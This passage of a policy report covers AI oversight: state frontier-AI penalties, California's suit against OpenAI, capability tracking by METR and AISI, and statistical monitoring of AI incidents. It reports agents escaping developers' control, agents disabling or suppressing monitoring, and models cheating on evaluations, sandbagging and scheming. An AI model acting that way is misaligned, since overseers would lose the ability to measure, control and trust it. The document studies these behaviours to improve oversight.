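Suppose a company announces that it has "no evidence" that its model can help build a biological weapon. The exception should protect the company if it ran serious tests that missed the ability. If it ran none, the statement might still be literally true, but a court could find it misleading, or decide that reassuring the public without checking was unreasonable. Much would depend on how the court interpreted "reasonable" in a field with few agreed standards for testing.

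The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, which is about $1 million every 90 seconds. Fines for several violations could add up, but a fine of this kind is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, and the bad publicity might matter more.

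Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, so enforcement depends heavily on that office's budget and priorities. A company hacked by AI agents, such as Hugging Face, can't sue under the frontier AI laws, though it might have a claim under older laws.

### The California lawsuit and other investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. A public nuisance interferes with the rights of a whole community, and lawyers have traditionally used the idea against hazards such as pollution.

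Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to ask about a wider pattern, but an official with legal powers asked and learned within weeks that there had been about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed.

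Even so, the state didn't learn much about each incident. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta still has to prove his allegations.

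The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts can count violations differently. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted each deceptive communication separately. An old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, and a court order could affect its work more than any fine.

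Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that state's participation.

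The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC, like Bonta, is using general laws that long predate frontier AI. These laws let officials act without waiting for a reportable incident under SB 53, but so far officials have mostly acted after harm became public.

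### Whether penalties discourage companies from looking

A company that looks for dangers may find something it has to disclose, and disclosure can delay a product, damage the company's reputation and give its opponents evidence. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had never looked for this behaviour would have had no such finding to publish.

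In a 2012 model of companies that sell risky products, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that companies may investigate less when they must disclose what they learn, because they can't keep quiet about bad results. This effect disappears if companies are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for any harm their products cause even if they weren't careless.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a serious flaw, which would cost $50 million to disclose and fix. The expected cost of testing is $12 million (2 + 0.2 × 50). If the company skips the test and faces no liability for harm, it saves the full $12 million. Now suppose that an undiscovered flaw has a 10% chance of causing harm for which the company would have to pay $1 billion. Skipping the test would then have an expected cost of $20 million (0.2 × 0.1 ×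 $1 billion), so testing would be cheaper.

Companies also have reasons to test. Many of their staff care about safety, customers want reliable products, and a hidden flaw can harm the company. Anthropic searched 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and published what it found. But the pressure not to test would be strongest when the results seemed likely to be bad, which is when the public most needs the test.

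The usual reply is that the law can require a minimum set of tests, so that a company breaks the law by not running them. SB 53 and the Illinois law let companies choose their own tests, so they can avoid penalties by promising fewer. State baseline standards like those in the November recommendations would close that gap.

A testing requirement also needs a penalty large enough to deter companies from skipping the test. In the example, a $1 million fine would leave the company $11 million better off for skipping it, even if the state caught every violation. The fine would have to exceed $12 million, or $24 million if the state caught only half of violations. A court order or a ban on releasing untested models could work better than a fine of that size.

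A company can run the minimum tests badly, for example by giving the model poor tools or stopping at the first reassuring result, so someone has to judge the quality of the tests as well as confirm that they took place. A fixed list of tests can also become outdated. The July version of SB 813 would have required California to review its standards at least once a year, but a company could learn of a new danger months before the next review and have no duty to investigate it.

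Regulators can encourage companies to look for problems by reducing the penalties for what they find, as well as by punishing them for not looking. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the fine when a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, unless the violation caused serious harm. A similar rule for AI would reduce the penalty a developer risks by finding an early warning sign. It would do little about lost sales or a delayed release, which probably worry frontier developers more.

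## Public tracking of AI capabilities by governments and expert panels

Several public bodies and research groups measure what the leading AI models can do and repeat the measurement as new models appear. In principle, this trend surveillance suits a danger that builds up across many companies, whereas auditors and investigators look at one company at a time, usually after it has published something or caused an accident.

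### Who publishes the measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the full *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, using automatically marked questions, simulated computer networks, attempts by experts to break safeguards, and controlled studies of people using AI. Among its findings:

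- Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- Success on tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.
- Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.
- More than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

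The last figure concerns people's reliance on AI, which can grow even if no model improves. Few other series measure it.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews existing research and runs no tests of its own. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. They estimated that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. The team had also issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025, because the field changes too quickly for a yearly report to keep up.

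The United Nations General Assembly created a third body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and must summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year to inform an annual meeting of governments. The panel's remit is broader than that of the report by Bengio and colleagues, who narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

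In November 2026, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the first report in a planned annual series. In it, Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, publishes evaluations of individual models, often Chinese ones, on no fixed schedule. In September 2025, it found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking.

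AISI has also measured whether the gap is closing, which a single comparison like this can't show. At hacking, two recent models whose weights anyone can download matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had mostly found a gap of six to ten months. A shrinking gap gives governments less time to prepare before an ability that a company has controlled becomes available to everyone.

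Governments also use data series from private research groups. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one index, using a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty. It can therefore add harder tests as models master the old ones. In December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before. The most influential series comes from METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

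### How a time horizon works

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the resulting chart as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and sets out the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

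1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an estimate.
2. It runs the AI model six times on each task and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon.

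The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t))), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the model has about an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on any one task can be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

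METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of record-setting models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold. The estimated doubling time since 2019 is longer, at 196 days.

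The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts on its harder tasks, a difference that could also change the doubling time.

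Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the fast growth since 2023, because GPT-4 started at under four minutes. But the horizon also grew quickly above 30 minutes, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 3.7 months.

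### One capability over successive estimates

AISI applied METR's method to hacking. AISI's *Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months, based on a November 2025 estimate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

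Suppose a government had relied on a single pass-or-fail test, such as whether a model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. Models would have failed throughout 2025. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview would have passed, since it completed all six of AISI's tasks of that length on every attempt. The trend gave some warning before that. A one-hour horizon grows to 2.8 hours after a year if it doubles every eight months, and to 5.9 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. An official who saw the estimated doubling time fall could have brought plans forward before any model passed the test.

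Some of that fall may come from the choice of period, because the *Trends Report* plotted progress from early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024. The other series also show faster growth in more recent periods. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that one of them, from the research firm Lyptus, used METR's method with ten security professionals.

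| Series | Longer trend | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software | 6.4 months since 2019 | 4.3 months since 2023, 2.9 months since 2024 |
| AISI, hacking | 8 months, as estimated in November 2025 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, hacking | 9.8 months since 2019 | 5.7 months since 2024 |

This agreement is good evidence that progress sped up, but all three groups use the same method, so any flaw in it would affect all their results. The agreement also doesn't show that the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

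Forecasts based on a trend can also be too low. One group of researchers measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which matters because overseers often rely on reading that reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the group forecast that the time horizon for such problems would exceed seven minutes by 2028. Its paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, more than a year before 2028.

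### When models outgrow the tests

A time horizon can be measured only if the model fails some of the tasks. When it succeeds at nearly all of them, which evaluators call saturation, the results don't show the task length at which success begins to fall, so the estimate could be almost anything above a certain length.

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI). By May, METR was labelling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them.

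Saturation also makes the results depend more on how analysts handle the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The correction would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days, but an error of up to 20% is large for anyone comparing a new model with a fixed limit.

In its hacking tests, AISI lets a model process at most 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task, because without a limit models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. When AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on whole networks, it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A constant limit could therefore hide part of the growth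 in danger, particularly since recent models benefit most from extra tokens.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are slow and expensive to build because someone has to spend days doing each one. METR added some in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these abilities was becoming more difficult. Models outgrow each new set of tests sooner when they improve faster, so the measurements are likely to be least precise when officials most need them.

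### Cheating, sandbagging and messy work

Models can also distort the results. Bengio and colleagues found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is unless reviewers catch it, which is partly why METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, makes a model look less capable than it is. The *Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously.

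Cheating or sandbagging would distort a trend mainly if it changed as models improved, because a steady amount would affect every model alike. If each new model recognised more of the tests and held back a little more, measured progress would slow while real progress continued, and an overseer might be reassured by an apparent plateau.

Benchmark tasks are also neater than real work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures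 were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

This is a strong objection to treating a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of an engineer's job. It is a weaker objection to the trend, although Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Hacking may resemble the benchmarks more than most work does, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has succeeded.

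Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't be enough to assess risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that assessing risk also requires tracing how an ability leads to harm and estimating how likely and severe that harm is. For example, AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the simulated attacker starts with access. Success on them doesn't show how often an attack on a well-defended bank would work.

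### Missing models and late reports

These series mostly cover models that companies have released or chosen to share. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and can't test all of those. In May 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measurement. An internal model like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face would normally be absent from METR's chart. AISI sometimes gets access before release, which can matter a good deal. After AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic provided a newer one that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before.

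METR got much deeper access to Anthropic for its assessment in November, but the company's redactions show that outsiders who see unreleased models may have to leave out the evidence that convinced them. Outsiders who measure only public models can publish nearly everything, but they may miss the most capable models.

Panels that need broad agreement face pressure to soften what they write. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, for example. Bengio and colleagues have more freedom, because the panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations gives them only technical feedback and they decide what to include. They also make no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to object to but leaves officials to work out how to respond to the findings. The published list of participating countries includes China but not the United States,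 where most of the leading developers are based.

Reports also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold between one annual edition and the next. The *Trends Report* covered models released up to October 2025 and gave a doubling time of eight months. That was still AISI's main public figure in February, when the institute privately reached a new estimate of 4.7 months, which it published in May. Ministers may have heard sooner, but companies and other governments relying on the public report had an outdated figure for about three months. AISI could shorten this delay by publishing new estimates sooner, without needing a better test.

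### Whether published warnings change decisions

Clear cases of a trend report changing a government's policy are hard to find. The best-documented influence is in California, where the working group behind SB 53 took its "evidence dilemma" from the first *International AI Safety Report*. But the group borrowed an argument for gathering evidence, not a measurement of growing danger.

In Britain, AISI shares its work on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. In spring 2026, the centre published advice on using AI models to find software flaws. AISI mentions this advice alongside its new doubling time but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

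Private forecasters have responded much faster. Five days after METR published its November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. However, changing a forecast takes little effort, while a government has to find money, pass rules and answer to the people those rules affect.

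The break-in at Hugging Face prompted far more government action than any trend line, including subpoenas and a state lawsuit within about four months. AISI had reported rising hacking ability since the previous December, but a trend involves no specific victim and sets no deadline for officials to respond.

### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had a much stronger system for tracking economic trends than exists for AI today. It reviewed nearly every country's economy each year and published global assessments twice a year. Yet its Independent Evaluation Office concluded in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that the IMF had given few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. The IMF had praised the financial systems of the United States and Britain, and in April 2007 it was still predicting strong world growth.

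The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread belief that large, rich economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Staff who disagreed had little incentive to say so. Different departments held different parts of the evidence, and the IMF's review process didn't connect them. One IMF publication mentioned some of the growing financial risks, but the optimistic headline forecasts overshadowed these warnings.

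The comparison holds best for combining evidence, because AI measurements are also scattered. METR tracks software, AISI tracks hacking, and companies hold the results for unreleased models. The comparison also holds for access. Before the crisis, the IMF's detailed reviews of financial systems were voluntary, and the United States hadn't agreed to one. The IMF made them mandatory for 25 important financial systems in 2010, after the crisis. AI companies can still decline to give evaluators access, as countries could once decline these reviews.

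Complacency is a less obvious parallel, since many people who measure AI capabilities took the job because they worry about them and are unlikely to assume that nothing can go wrong. Groupthink could still affect them if they all trusted the same kind of test or became too ready to see acceleration. Officials who depend on AI for economic growth also have a reason to prefer reassuring findings, as finance ministries did before 2008.

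### Financial stability reports

Central banks offer a test of whether regular public warnings help. By 2011, about 80 countries published financial stability reports, which assess the dangers building up in their banks and markets. In *Financial Stability Reports: What Are They Good For?* (2012), Martin Čihák, Sònia Muñoz and colleagues at the IMF found only a weak link between publishing a report and having a stable financial system. Better reports tended to go with greater stability, but many did not assess future risks or analyse how trouble at one institution could spread to others.

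The link with quality doesn't prove that good reports make banks safer, since a competent central bank might produce both a better report and a more stable system. Still, the weak result for publication alone suggests that governments setting up AI panels shouldn't expect much from a report just because it comes out regularly.

The weaknesses that Čihák and colleagues identified also appear in AI reporting. AISI states that its *Trends Report* isn't a forecast, and most of its figures describe one model at a time. They don't show what could happen when thousands of agents from several companies work on the same networks. An AI institute also has less power than a central bank to act on its own warnings. Many central banks can make banks hold more capital, whereas AISI has to persuade a minister or a company to act.

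## How repeated reports can reveal gradual change

Each report on AI risk describes one moment, but a series of reports can reveal a rise too slow to see in any one of them, provided that the reports come often enough and count the same things in the same way.

### How much changes between reports

If a capability doubles every d months and a report appears every T months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reports. With d = 4, which is close to METR's recent estimate for software tasks, that factor is about 1.7 for quarterly reports and 8 for annual ones. With d = 2, it is about 2.8 for quarterly reports and 64 for annual ones. Halving the doubling time squares this factor, so a reporting schedule that suits today's pace can soon become too slow.

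Writing and reading a report also take time. If they take L months, officials' newest information can be T + L months old just before the next report reaches them, and the capability may have grown by a factor of 2^((T+L)/d) in that time. The table compares no delay with a two-month delay.

| Doubling time | Quarterly, no delay | Quarterly, two months' delay | Yearly, no delay | Yearly, two months' delay |
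|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 8 times | 11 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 times | 64 times | 128 times |

Two months is fairly quick. METR's November finding about Anthropic took 113 days, enough time for a capability that doubles every four months to reach 1.9 times its starting level.

Suppose officials never want the true capability to be more than 1.5 times what their latest report describes. T + L then can't exceed about 0.58d, which is 2.3 months when d = 4 and 1.2 months when d = 2. When d = 2, a two-month delay exceeds the limit by itself, so even daily reports wouldn't help unless somebody also read them faster.

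### The cumulative sum test

Incident counts vary by chance, so a company that averages five incidents a quarter will sometimes have two and sometimes nine, even if the underlying risk has not changed. An official who reacted to every increase would usually be wrong, but one who waited for a startlingly high count could miss a gradual rise.

Factories have the same problem when the quality of their output slips a little. In 1954, the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a solution, the cumulative sum test, which keeps a running total of how far each new count exceeds a reference level. One high count adds something to the total and a later low count removes it, but a run of slightly high counts keeps building up. In symbols:

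S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the count in period t, k is the reference level and S_t is the running total, which starts at zero. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet spell doesn't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose an agency receives reports of 5, 6, 7 and 8 incidents in four quarters, and has set both k and h at 5.

| Quarter | Incidents (x) | Excess over k | Running total (S) |
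|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth quarter, although no single quarter's count is unusually high. If incidents occur independently at an average of five a quarter, the standard deviation is about 2.2. A common factory rule, which flags only counts more than three standard deviations from the average, would not flag anything below 12. The yearly total wouldn't stand out either, since 26 incidents is only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 20. Someone who saw only yearly totals, as the public may under SB 53, would have little reason to worry.

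### False alarms and detection delay

A lower limit h catches a rise sooner but causes more false alarms from chance variation. The table applies three limits to the same example and shows the average time before a false alarm if the true rate stayed at five a quarter.

| Limit (h) | Alarm in the example | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Third quarter | 1.4 years |
| 5 | Fourth quarter | 3.4 years |
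| 10 | Sixth quarter, if the next counts are 9 and 10 | Nearly 9 years |

Raising h from 5 to 10 makes false alarms much rarer, but it adds six months to the detection delay, during which a capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 2.8. The best setting depends on what follows an alarm. A false alarm every 17 months is a minor burden if an official only telephones the company and asks for its logs, but it would be a very heavy one if each alarm stopped the company's research.

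The waits would probably be shorter for real AI incidents, which tend to come in clusters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. A single faulty model could therefore set off the alarm even if there is no wider trend.

Updating the reference level, k, every year can hide a gradual rise. Suppose an agency restarts the test every January and sets k to the previous year's quarterly average. If incidents rise from five a quarter to six the next year, S reaches only 4 by December, and k then becomes six. If the rate keeps rising by one each year, it doubles to ten after five years without an alarm. The agency could avoid this by keeping the original k or by carrying S over from one year to the next.

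The test still needs a threshold, h, which someone chooses in advance. But officials can choose it without knowing how much capability is dangerous, which nobody knows. They need to know what is normal and how large a change deserves an investigation. The test's weakness is that it looks for change from the normal level and ignores how bad that level is. If serious incidents hold steady at 50 a quarter and k is also 50, the test never raises a lasting alarm, however bad 50 incidents may be.

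### Three reasons a count can rise

The arithmetic above assumes that reported incidents track real ones. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which multiply together:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share reported

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations or hours of work by AI agents. If a company has 100 incidents and reports 40% of them, the state counts 40. If incidents double to 200 but the company reports only 20%, the state still counts 40. The cumulative sum test would miss the increase because the reported count has not changed.

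The count can also rise when nothing has become more dangerous, because more people may be using the models or a company may have improved its monitoring. If a database dated the intrusions in Anthropic's old test logs by when the company found them, it would show a sudden jump that reflected the company's search more than any change in the models.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds errors in both directions in the available data. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that growing underreporting is probably by far the larger effect in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that human editors maintain. Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic have a different problem, because they depend on how much each company invests in detection and on criteria that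 may change.

### What the public databases can show

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Both series show a sharp rise in reported incidents, but because both rely heavily on the news, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

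Incident databases also differ in how much they record. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to incidents. The OECD notes that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor substitute for an incident rate because it depends on what journalists write about, not how much people use AI. By early December, the OECD monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,900 more than in mid-September, but a running total would have grown even if the rate of new incidents had halved.

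Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much the counting method matters. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support. In their sample from the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same death can appear as a new incident.

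The number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. But a few of the later entries described whole groups of people, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users. Counting the people or conversations in each entry instead gives a rise from 2 to at least 10,014. An official could therefore report either a sixfold or a five-thousandfold increase from the same database.

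The researchers then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations where the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, chatbots became considerably safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million. A developer checking whether its safeguards work should look at the share of bad responses, while a government worried about a critical period should also look at the total. The figures are rough because the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell,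 and a 10% chance that both had risen. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

Late additions to a database also make the cumulative sum test detect an increase later. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database keeps changing its totals for past years, so the count for the most recent period is incomplete. If only 75% of incidents reach a database in the quarter when they happen, a true count of 8 first appears as 6.

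The gaps are also systematic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company disclosures, finds that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. If people switched from those companies' models to less-covered ones, reported incidents could fall even if harm didn't. Gradual harms are the most likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes, for example, that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report.

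### A comparison series

One way to separate a real rise in incidents from growing attention is to measure the attention too. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.4 million posts on X about AI and possible misbehaviour. They used language models to pick out posts with screenshots or shared conversations that gave clear evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals the user didn't intend) or related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents over five months.

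Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Over the same period, posts on the subject that passed a first, looser screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had risen only 1.7-fold, there would have been about 110 in the last month, so more online discussion is unlikely to explain the whole increase. It is still unclear whether the models behaved worse, because people were also using more AI agents and may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

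Their research centre now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the earlier study had already found 319 in the month to mid-March. If the two counts used the same method, incidents fell by around half in the spring before rising again. The July figure may also reflect the Hugging Face break-in, which made people more alert to this kind of behaviour.

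The observatory recorded over 1,600 cases in 2026 and believes the true number is higher. It can record a case only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X, and most of the people who did so were software developers (Eastern Eye, 2026). An AI agent that misled a hospital administrator would probably never appear in its records.

### Links that totals hide

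Even complete incident counts can hide a pattern. Suppose six companies each report one incident, and in every case an agent used the same trick to switch off its monitoring. An anonymised summary that lists "six incidents" would look the same if the incidents had nothing in common. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can collect full data on their own systems, while public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad types. People comparing incidents across companies therefore usually lack the details they need to see a connection.

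Splitting reports between agencies can hide even a large rise in their number. In the European Union, reports about high-risk AI systems go to national authorities, and reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine them. Suppose each of 27 national authorities normally receives one report a quarter, and the rate doubles everywhere, so that each now typically receives two. At the old rate, an authority would still receive two or more by chance in about a quarter of reporting periods, so none of them has much reason to act. Someone with all the reports would typically see 54 instead of 27, a difference of more than five standard deviations.

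### Making the counts comparable

Pooling the reports is the simplest remedy, at least technically. Agencies would need to share enough detail to recognise the same event in two reports and to link incidents with a common cause. They could share this detail confidentially and publish only totals.

Pooled reports are useful only if everyone counts the same things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly argues that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Definitions will sometimes have to change as models do. An agency can then count at least one period under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the new definition.

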